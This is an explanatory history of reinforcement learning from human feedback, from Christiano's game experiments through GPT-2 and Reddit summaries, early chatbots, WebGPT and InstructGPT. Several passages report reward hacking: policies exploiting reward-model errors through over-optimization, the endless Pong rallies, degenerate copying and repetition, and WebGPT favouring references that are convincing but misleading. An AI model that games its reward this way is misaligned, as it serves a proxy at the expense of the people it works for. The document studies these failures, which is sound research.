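# How RLHF came to chatbots, and the 2022 race to release open versions

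## How training on human preferences works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the first model so that the second model scores its outputs highly. Researchers tried the method on video games and simulated robots before applying it to text. In 2022 the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind presented assistants trained with it, and OpenAI's ChatGPT made it widely known at the end of that year.

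A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. This stage is called pretraining, and the resulting model is called a base model. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows how two models continue the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and moves on to John McCain, a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, answers "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

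Both models produce the right name. The base model continues the text as a page about office-holders might, while the assistant treats the words as a question. The difference is clearer when the model is asked to do a task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, as if the request had come from a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT, which they had trained on human feedback, began to tell the story. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining and so had a limited ability to teach new ones.

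### Supervised fine-tuning

The recipe of Ouyang and colleagues, which was standard for a few years, has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in this case), and the base model trains to reproduce those answers one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token the person wrote. Training reduces the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Pretraining uses the same loss, but Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that in SFT developers usually count only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

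SFT alone yields a usable assistant, but learning by imitation has limits. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the loss does not separate important errors from trivial ones, so an invented fact may be penalized no more than an unexpected synonym. The loss also rewards the model for copying the weak answers in the data along with the strong ones. SFT also needs people who can write the answers, and few people can write a very good poem, though most can tell which of two is better.

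### Preference comparisons and the reward model

In the second step, people therefore judge outputs instead of writing them. A labeler reads a prompt and two outputs and marks the better one. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The first output cites Rayleigh scattering, in which the atmosphere scatters short wavelengths more than long ones. The second says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The resulting preference comparison contains the prompt, the preferred output and the rejected one, but not the labeler's reason for choosing.

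Ouyang and colleagues sped up labeling by having labelers rank four to nine outputs to the same prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which gives a fair idea of how noisy such data is.

These comparisons train a reward model. Developers usually take the SFT model, remove the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and substitute a layer that produces a single number: the score r(x, y) of an output y to a prompt x. No labeler ever supplied such a number, only choices between pairs. The bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every output has some positive strength p, and that a judge prefers output i to output j with probability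 p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e^r, where r can be any number, the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible, and that amounts to minimizing, over all the comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

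Suppose the reward model scores one output 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the first output. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler prefers the second output, which had an implied chance of only 27%, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training changes the scores much more. Equal scores imply a 50% chance for each output, so the loss is 0.69 whichever one the labeler prefers.

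Only the difference between two scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 are equivalent to 1.2 and 0.2. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the whole scale so that the answers their labelers had written scored zero on average.

The Bradley-Terry model also makes a strong assumption, that all answers to a prompt can be placed on a single scale from worse to better. It cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it cannot distinguish an output that half the labelers love and half detest from one that everybody finds average. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". In practice it works tolerably well. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of their labelers and tested them on the remaining fifth, the models picked the preferred output 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as one labeler agreed with another.

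### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The third step needs prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) but no further human answers. The model being trained, known as the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes an output, called a rollout, for each prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs, train a new reward model and repeat the process.

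The score is not the whole reward. Stiennon and colleagues, and Ouyang and colleagues after them, subtracted a penalty:

reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the output under the policy, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log-ratio over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is why the penalty is called the KL penalty.

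If an output has a score of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 15, and β is 0.02, the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 1.7. A log-ratio of 15 means that the policy is over three million times as likely as the reference model to write exactly this text. For an answer of 100 tokens, that is equivalent to raising each token's probability by about 16%. A rival output with a lower score of 1.9 but a log-ratio of 5 would have a higher reward of 1.8.

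Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's outputs, which could collapse into one pattern if the policy only maximized its score. It also keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because there is little reason to trust the model's scores on other text.

Most early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to turn rewards into changes in the policy. PPO raises the probability of the tokens in an output that did better than expected and lowers it when the output did worse. Generating rollouts is slow, so taking several steps on each batch saves time; Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts common practice at one to four. But each step moves the policy further from the version that generated the batch, which makes the batch a less reliable guide for further updates. PPO therefore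 compares each token's current probability with its probability when the batch was generated. Once a token whose probability should rise has gained more than a set fraction, say 20%, it stops contributing to the update. For example, a token that started at a probability of 0.10 gets no further push above 0.12 until the next batch. The same limit applies in the other direction to tokens whose probability should fall. This slows change from batch to batch, while the KL penalty restrains how far the policy moves overall from its starting point.

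To judge whether a token did better than expected, PPO needs an expectation, which the value function provides. The reward model scores only finished outputs, so a 200-token answer gets a single score, and a 0.5 might be excellent for a difficult prompt but poor for an easy one. The value function is another network that predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come. PPO makes a token more or less likely according to the gap between that prediction and what follows. If the prediction is 1.5 halfway through an answer and drops to 0.4 after a sentence with an invented date, PPO mostly penalizes that sentence rather than the sound paragraph before it. Lambert shows in *Lecture 3* that subtracting a baseline like this prediction, which does not depend on the chosen token, removes much of the noise from the updates without changing their average direction.

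The value function usually starts as a copy of the reward model and trains alongside the policy to minimize the squared error of its predictions. Stiennon and colleagues kept its parameters separate from the policy's because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training.

### Over-optimization

A reward model approximates human preferences imperfectly, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. Early in training, output quality tends to rise with the score. Later, the policy reaches outputs that the reward model scores highly but people don't like, and the score keeps rising while quality falls. This is called over-optimization. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than plainer ones, and repeated rare tokens that raise the score through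 some quirk of the reward model. Over-optimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy scores well even on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

Measuring this effect with human judges is expensive because it takes many labels at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against one of the small models and scored its outputs with the gold model. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning it followed the curve d(a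 − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Because the gold model only stands in for human judges, the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where the peak would be with people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later work found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model.

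Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. Ouyang and colleagues added it to reduce over-optimization, and Lambert calls it the main defense and says it reduces the problem even at a given distance from the reference model. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, policies at the same distance earned the same gold score whatever the penalty, so its effect resembled stopping the training sooner. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings. On either account, the penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model's errors but does not correct them.

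### Four models in memory

PPO-based RLHF normally keeps four language models loaded at once. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) sets out where each one comes from:

| Model | Starts as | Changes during this step? | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Copy of the SFT model | Yes | Writes the outputs |
| Reference model | Copy of the SFT model | No | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Trained on preference comparisons | No | Scores finished outputs |
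| Value function | Copy of the reward model | Yes | Predicts the reward at each token |

The two models being trained use most of the memory. A frozen model needs only its parameters, at 2 bytes each. A model in training also needs room for the gradients (the direction in which to move each parameter) and the optimizer's running records. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 18 bytes per parameter for a model in training, and so 40 for the four models together if they are the same size. With 7 billion parameters each, the four need 280 GB, compared with 126 GB for supervised fine-tuning of one such model. A large data-center chip such as Nvidia's A100 holds at most 80 GB, so the job needs at least four of them before it processes any text.

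PPO training also takes time. In an experiment with 4-billion-parameter models on eight A100s, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) measured 582 seconds for a full PPO step, including 151 seconds for updating the value function. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, both to save compute and because larger reward models had proved unstable in training. *Efficient RLHF* trained only small add-on matrices inside the policy and the value function, and skipped the comparison with full PPO, citing "extreme cost".

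## Human feedback in games, text and early chatbots, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, two groups of researchers worked on reinforcement learning from people's reactions and took little from each other, mainly the KL penalty. One group, at OpenAI and at first also DeepMind, began with video games, moved on to text, and developed the three-step recipe described above. The other group, at Stanford, Facebook, Montreal, MIT and elsewhere, wanted better chatbots and tried several ways of turning conversation into reward.

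### Games and simulated robots

People can recognize some goals that they can't easily write down as a formula. A programmer can reward a simulated robot for its forward speed, but it is unclear what formula would reward a good backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the formula with a person who watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair.

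While the policy acted in the game or simulator, people compared clips of what it did, and a neural network learned to predict the reward behind their choices. The network used the Bradley-Terry model and scored each clip as the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. The policy therefore got a reward at every step, even though people judged only whole clips. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since even a careful person sometimes makes a mistake when one clip is plainly better. They usually trained three predictors and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most, but in some tasks choosing pairs this way made the results worse.

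The researchers tested the method by hiding the real score from the policy. On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the policy beat a standard algorithm with access to the score, because labelers rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q*bert, it never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

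A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright, a task with no existing score, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost at about $36 for labor and $25 for computing. Earlier systems had learned rewards from human preferences in much simpler settings, and this work made the method cheap enough to use with deep neural networks.

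When people gave all their comparisons at the beginning, the predictor learned only part of the real reward, and the policy exploited what the predictor had missed. In Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep comparing behavior as the policy changes.

### From GPT-2 to Reddit summaries

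*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. In two of the four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labelers from the company Scale AI chose the best of four continuations. The reward model extended Bradley-Terry to four options, so the probability of choosing option b was e^(r_b) divided by the sum of e^(r_i) over all four.

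In these tasks, labelers judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the policy produced meaningless strings of cheerful words, such as "easily easily easily", that scored well. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model, with the penalty, whose continuations people preferred to the original GPT-2's at least 86% of the time. In the cheerful task, 77% of the time, people also preferred its continuations to those of a model trained against an automatic classifier of positive reviews. Increasing the data to 20,000 comparisons made almost no difference.

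The other two tasks, summarizing news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, went less well. With 60,000 comparisons, the policy became what the paper calls a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, which was not what the researchers meant by good summarizing. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. They had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are likely to be accurate and quick to check. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per task themselves, they found that 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation.

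A coding error showed how closely a policy follows its reward. While reorganizing their code, the researchers reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy received the highest reward for the text labelers would like least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model still wrote natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only when it had finished. They suggested letting labelers stop training, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

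Ziegler and colleagues published code and some of their labels. They blamed their weak summaries mainly on data quality. Two of the researchers picked the same best option about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a hired labeler agreed only about 40% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Collecting comparisons continuously during training had made it hard to spot poor labelers in time, so the team planned to collect data in large batches instead.

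A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. Six of the nine team members had worked on the GPT-2 paper. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a choice between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used larger models, built like GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

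In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those the posts' own authors had written. For a model ten times as large that had learned by imitation, the rate was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than both, with a rate of about 65% even after a correction for its longer summaries. It also summarized news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, though it had never trained on any.

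The reward model, however, tended to favor longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model chose the better version 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. When the team optimized too heavily against an earlier reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labor, so the team could not afford to have people write an equally careful set of summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that feedback beats imitation of Reddit users, who wrote their summaries casually, but not that it beats imitation of experts.

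Ziegler and colleagues thought dialogue especially suitable for training with human feedback because its goal is hard to define without the person taking part, and Stiennon and colleagues listed it first among further uses. By then, other researchers had been training chatbots with reinforcement learning for several years.

### Chatbots with hand-written and human rewards

Reinforcement learning had long been used in dialogue systems for narrow tasks, where the system chose from a short list of actions, such as asking for a missing detail. Open conversation was harder. Neural chatbots of the mid-2010s, trained to predict the next line in film subtitles and similar text, tended to give answers like "I don't know", which fit almost any question and end the conversation.

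Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to fix this with a reward that they wrote by hand:

reward = 0.25 × ease of answering + 0.25 × new information + 0.5 × coherence

The first term gave a higher reward to lines that were less likely to provoke one of eight listed dull replies. The second penalized the bot for repeating the meaning of its previous turn. The third measured how well the reply and the preceding turns predicted each other. Two copies of the bot then talked to each other for up to five turns, and reinforcement learning adjusted them to earn more reward over the whole exchange. In a typical change, the reply "I'm 16" became "I'm 16, why are you asking?"

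The training used no human feedback, and people judged only the results. Their judgments fit the bot's design. In whole conversations they preferred the new bot 72% of the time and the earlier one 12% of the time, but for single replies the split was 40% to 36%. Simulated conversations also grew from 3.40 to 4.48 turns. This is weaker evidence, because a conversation counted as over when a bot gave a dull reply, and the reward directly discouraged lines likely to prompt one. The researchers acknowledged the limits of their reward formula and wrote that the system should ideally "receive real rewards from humans".

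Later the same year, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) took that step in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, which had the same first author. They trained a bot at Facebook to answer questions, many of them about films, with feedback from a teacher that was either a simulator or a worker on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The feedback consisted of a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and written comments such as "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton".

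Li and colleagues compared three ways for the bot to learn from a teacher's feedback. In the simplest, the bot imitated only those of its answers that had earned a reward. In the second, an older algorithm called REINFORCE adjusted the probability of each answer by its reward minus a predicted baseline, much as PPO later did. In the third, the bot learned to predict what the teacher would say in response to its answer, which gave it information about which answers were right without numerical rewards. Performance rose over repeated rounds of feedback, and the bot could learn from large batches of conversations. Ziegler and colleagues later cited the finding about batches in support of their own plan to work that way. The bot trained directly on the feedback, without a reward model, and chose its answers from a list of candidates, a simpler task than later chatbots had.

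The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms entered a chatbot called MILABOT in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. MILABOT combined many smaller systems, each of which could propose a reply by filling in a template, retrieving text or generating it. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) used crowdsourced data and conversations with real users to train the part that chose among the proposals. Reinforcement learning thus improved the selection of replies that the component systems had produced. In tests that assigned users to different versions, MILABOT did significantly better than many competing systems.

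Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, trained a chatbot on human feedback without reinforcement learning. Their "self-feeding" chatbot used the sentiment in users' messages and asked users what it should have said instead. The users' answers became examples for supervised training. A correction carries more information than a vote because it supplies a better reply as well as judging the old one. But corrections take more effort from users, and the bot can only imitate what users write.

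### Learning from laughter and votes

The closest approach to the later recipe came from MIT, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019). The researchers put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They doubted that people would press rating buttons often enough, so they looked for signs of enjoyment in what users typed. Their formulas rewarded positive sentiment, long conversations, similarity between the user's words and the bot's, and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the bot for asking questions.

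The bots learned offline, from this fixed collection, without trying out new replies during training. This let the researchers test a bot before anyone talked to it and reduced the risk that users would teach it abuse, but it made learning harder. The method they used, Q-learning, estimates the future reward of each possible next word and favors the word with the highest estimate. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words and a small dataset, many of those estimates are guesses, and the highest is often just the biggest overestimate. An offline bot can't correct these errors by trying its guesses in conversation.

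They dealt with this in two ways. They made several noisy estimates of each value and used the lowest. And they tied the bot to the language model it started from, by maximizing

r/c + log p(word) − log π(word)

Here p is the word's probability under the original model, π is its probability under the bot in training, and c is a constant. Multiplying by c gives r − c log(π/p), which is the penalized reward from the previous section with c in place of β. Two months later, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they had followed this 2019 paper and a 2017 paper by Jaques on generating sequences such as music. Stiennon and colleagues also credited the 2019 paper. The mathematics is older than both papers, but the KL penalty reached OpenAI's language models through them.

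The penalty worked. A bot without it asked a question at every turn, used the maximum number of words and produced sentences like "where did you say to me?" The bots with the penalty spoke recognizable English and became polite and cheerful. Users rated the bots on five seven-point scales, and the total was 11.91 for the bot without the penalty and 14.67 for the best bot with it.

However, both bots in that comparison were trained by reinforcement learning. Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that, compared with the model they had started from, their bots drew more signs of enjoyment from users but did not get better ratings for quality. In a follow-up study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues collected 46,061 pairs, trained on the 45,179 left after filtering out profanity and invalid messages, and had 80 people rate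 the bots. The original model scored 16.03 in total, the best bot with a combined reward scored 12.18, and the unconstrained bot scored 8.70. Users rated the chatbot lower after reinforcement learning, mostly because it repeated itself. The researchers suspected that with so little data the bots had settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards before.

Both studies also trained a bot only on users' votes, cast with buttons to approve or reject a reply. In 2019 this bot scored 13.00, compared with 15.40 for one trained on users' sentiment. In 2020 it scored 14.53, about the same as the sentiment bot and below the original model, though the margins of error overlap. Users were told to vote but seldom did. The bot that did best in the second study, at 15.48, was trained on a single reward for avoiding repetition, which depends only on the bot's own words. Jaques and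 colleagues concluded that what to reward remained an open question.

### Who first applied RLHF to a chatbot?

If RLHF includes any dialogue system that learns by reinforcement from people, it predates neural chatbots. In 2011, Gašić and colleagues published work on improving spoken dialogue systems through "live interaction with human subjects". Christiano and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Sugiyama and colleagues, on preference learning for dialogue control, as one of their predecessors. Systems in this tradition chose from carefully limited sets of actions, and few people who discuss RLHF chatbots today have them in mind.

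Neural chatbots were first trained with human feedback in 2016. That year, Li and colleagues' film bot learned from a teacher's rewards. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021), a survey, names a second candidate from 2016, a dialogue agent that Asghar and colleagues trained by supervised learning in two stages and then by reinforcement learning on its interactions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* came earlier but does not count, because its rewards were hand-written and people had no part in the training.

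Jaques and colleagues were therefore not the first to use human reactions. They claimed only to be the first to train dialogue models offline on real human interactions. Their 2019 bots resemble the later assistants more than any earlier bots do, since they wrote open-ended replies word by word and were trained under a KL penalty. Some of the usual reasons for excluding them are weak. Implicit signals are a questionable form of feedback, but one bot learned from explicit votes. Offline training does not disqualify them either, because Ziegler and colleagues got equally good results on their style tasks when they collected all the comparisons in advance. Network size is also a weak reason, because it is separate from the training method.

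A better reason to exclude the MIT bots is that they had no learned reward model. They learned from formulas and raw votes, while in the 2022 recipe a model trained on people's comparisons scores text that nobody has judged. According to Ziegler and colleagues, another 2019 project, by Yi and colleagues, learned rewards from people to improve a dialogue model but used them for supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. If RLHF requires both a learned reward model and reinforcement learning, none of the chatbots described here used it, and OpenAI had so far applied the full method only to continuing and summarizing text. A claim from 2021 or later to be the first use of RLHF in dialogue can be correct under this definition, provided the definition is stated.

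### Why the dialogue work had little influence

The simplest explanation for why few others copied the early chatbot experiments is that the results gave them little reason to. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues showed that a small summarization model could beat one ten times its size, while Jaques and colleagues reported that users preferred their chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning. Earlier chatbot experiments had produced real but narrow improvements: livelier exchanges between two bots, better answers about films, and better choices among ready-made replies.

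The difference in results was probably due in large part to the feedback. Paid labelers judged every pair they saw, and a reward model could extend those judgments to new text. Chatbot users rarely laughed and voted even less often. Sentiment was plentiful, but it didn't measure the quality of the answers, since a person can enjoy a conversation in which the answers are poor. When Jaques and colleagues checked their formulas against users' votes, they found that replies users upvoted did not lead to longer conversations, although they had used length as a reward the year before.

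The starting models also differed. The MIT team used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and trained them on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. Users gave the best of them 2.65 out of 7 for quality. OpenAI started with GPT-2 and later used models like GPT-3, which had been trained on far more text. OpenAI later argued that RLHF mainly brings out abilities a model already has. If so, there was much less to bring out in the MIT chatbots. Jaques and colleagues described their method as suitable for any architecture, so it might have worked with a large model, though they would still have needed to work out what to reward.

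The two lines of research also had different goals. Most of the chatbot researchers aimed for small talk that people would enjoy and continue, and their rewards encouraged questions, cheerfulness and length. The text researchers judged an output by how well it did a stated job. That standard is easier to apply to an assistant that has to explain a contract or correct a program.

Finally, the people who built the text systems went on to build assistants. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote all three papers, from the 2017 paper with the backflip to the 2020 paper on summaries, and Amodei later headed Anthropic. Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu worked on the summaries before they led the paper on InstructGPT. They brought their code, their way of managing labelers and their knowledge of what had gone wrong. Later accounts trace the same lineage. Lambert's list of early RLHF breakthroughs, for example,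 goes from deep reinforcement learning to summaries and then to instructions, and leaves out the chatbots.

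## OpenAI's question-answering and instruction-following models, 2021 to 2022

After its work on summaries, OpenAI applied human feedback to much more varied tasks. WebGPT, which it presented in December 2021, answered general questions using a web browser. InstructGPT followed in January 2022 and carried out whatever written requests OpenAI's customers sent.

### WebGPT

A labeler can check a summary against the original post, but an answer to a general question may contain claims that take a long time to look up. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) therefore trained GPT-3 to collect and cite sources. OpenAI said the citations made it easier for people to give feedback on accuracy. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

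The researchers built a text-only browser. At each step, the model receives a written summary with the question, its past actions and the part of the page it has reached, and it replies with one command. This summary is its only record of earlier steps. The model can search Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, go back or find a phrase. It can also quote a passage, which the browser saves with the page's title and domain. Once the model ends the search or reaches a limit, it receives the question and the saved passages and writes its answer. The browser hides results from Reddit and Quora to prevent the model from copying answers from those sites.

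GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so people first answered about 6,200 questions in the same browser, and the model learned to imitate what they did through supervised fine-tuning. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, spending roughly ten minutes on each pair. They rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and gave an overall verdict, but did not have to research the facts themselves. Only the overall verdict was used to train the reward model.

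Nakano and colleagues used the reward model for PPO training with a KL penalty and for best-of-n selection, also known as rejection sampling. In best-of-n selection, the fine-tuned model researches and answers the same question n times, and the reward model picks the answer with the highest score. This needs no further training, but each answer takes n times as much computing. With the 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the fine-tuned model 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO-trained model's answers to the fine-tuned model's 58% of the time. Using both methods together was hardly better than selection alone.

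The researchers suggest several reasons. Sixty-four attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model scores them after seeing what each one found. PPO needs careful tuning and makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves less to choose from. The reward model had also trained mostly on answers from fine-tuned models and best-of-n selection, so it may have been easier to exploit with PPO. A simple calculation supports this last reason. Picking the best of 64 can make any particular attempt at most 64 times as likely as before, a log-ratio of at most 4.2. The researchers stopped PPO on the largest model at an average log-ratio of about 12, much further from the text the reward model had mostly trained on.

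People preferred the model's best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The comparison with the demonstrators is stronger evidence because they and the model used the same browser, cited sources and worked to similar criteria. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the model's citations and hired new judges, but differences in style remained, and many questions on the forum get only a few hasty answers.

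WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training rewards a model for finding references that labelers consider convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The model also usually accepted the assumptions in a question. In a small test on conspiracy theories and misconceptions, it seemed to make more errors when the question assumed the false belief was true.

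### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI's customers reached GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other programs send text to a model. They used it for advertisements, stories, translation, classification and many other tasks, so InstructGPT needed feedback on all of these. OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models on January 27, 2022. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI released the 68-page paper the same day, but the version researchers usually cite dates from March.

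At first there were few instructions to train on. GPT-3 continued text, so customers wrote the beginnings of texts for it. Labelers therefore made up the first instructions and answered them, and OpenAI trained an early model on the results by supervised fine-tuning. In January 2021 it put this model on the Playground, a web page where customers could try out models. The requests they typed there, with a notice that OpenAI might train on them, supplied most of the later prompts. Ouyang and colleagues describe three training sets:

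| Used for | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

InstructGPT learned by imitation mainly from answers to prompts the labelers had written themselves, while the rankings used to train its reward model mostly compared answers to customers' prompts. About 46% of the prompts in the ranking data asked for a piece of writing, 11% asked for ideas, and only 8% were chat. InstructGPT was therefore an instruction-following model rather than a dialogue assistant. At least 96% of the data was in English.

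OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the answers. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they could recognize sensitive speech for. Of the 19 labelers who later answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American, at 17%.

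OpenAI instructed its labelers to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful output answers the question a person meant to ask. A truthful one corrects a false premise, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should say that she did not. In borderline cases, labelers were to choose the output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

These aims can conflict. Labelers put helpfulness first when they judged training data, but the researchers had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers were still working out how to train a model to refuse some requests. They worried that it might also refuse innocent ones, and that different applications would need different rules.

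### A small model preferred to a large one

In the best-known result, labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better when the prompt begins with a few examples of instructions and good answers, so two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for the best opening. When GPT-3's prompts began with the winning opening, labelers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

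Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks written as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The collections favor tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and short factual answers, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

Reinforcement learning accounts for a substantial part of the improvement. Labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size given only supervised fine-tuning, a clearer gain than PPO had produced for WebGPT. The test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Labelers who had produced no training data had similar preferences, although they came from the same two suppliers.

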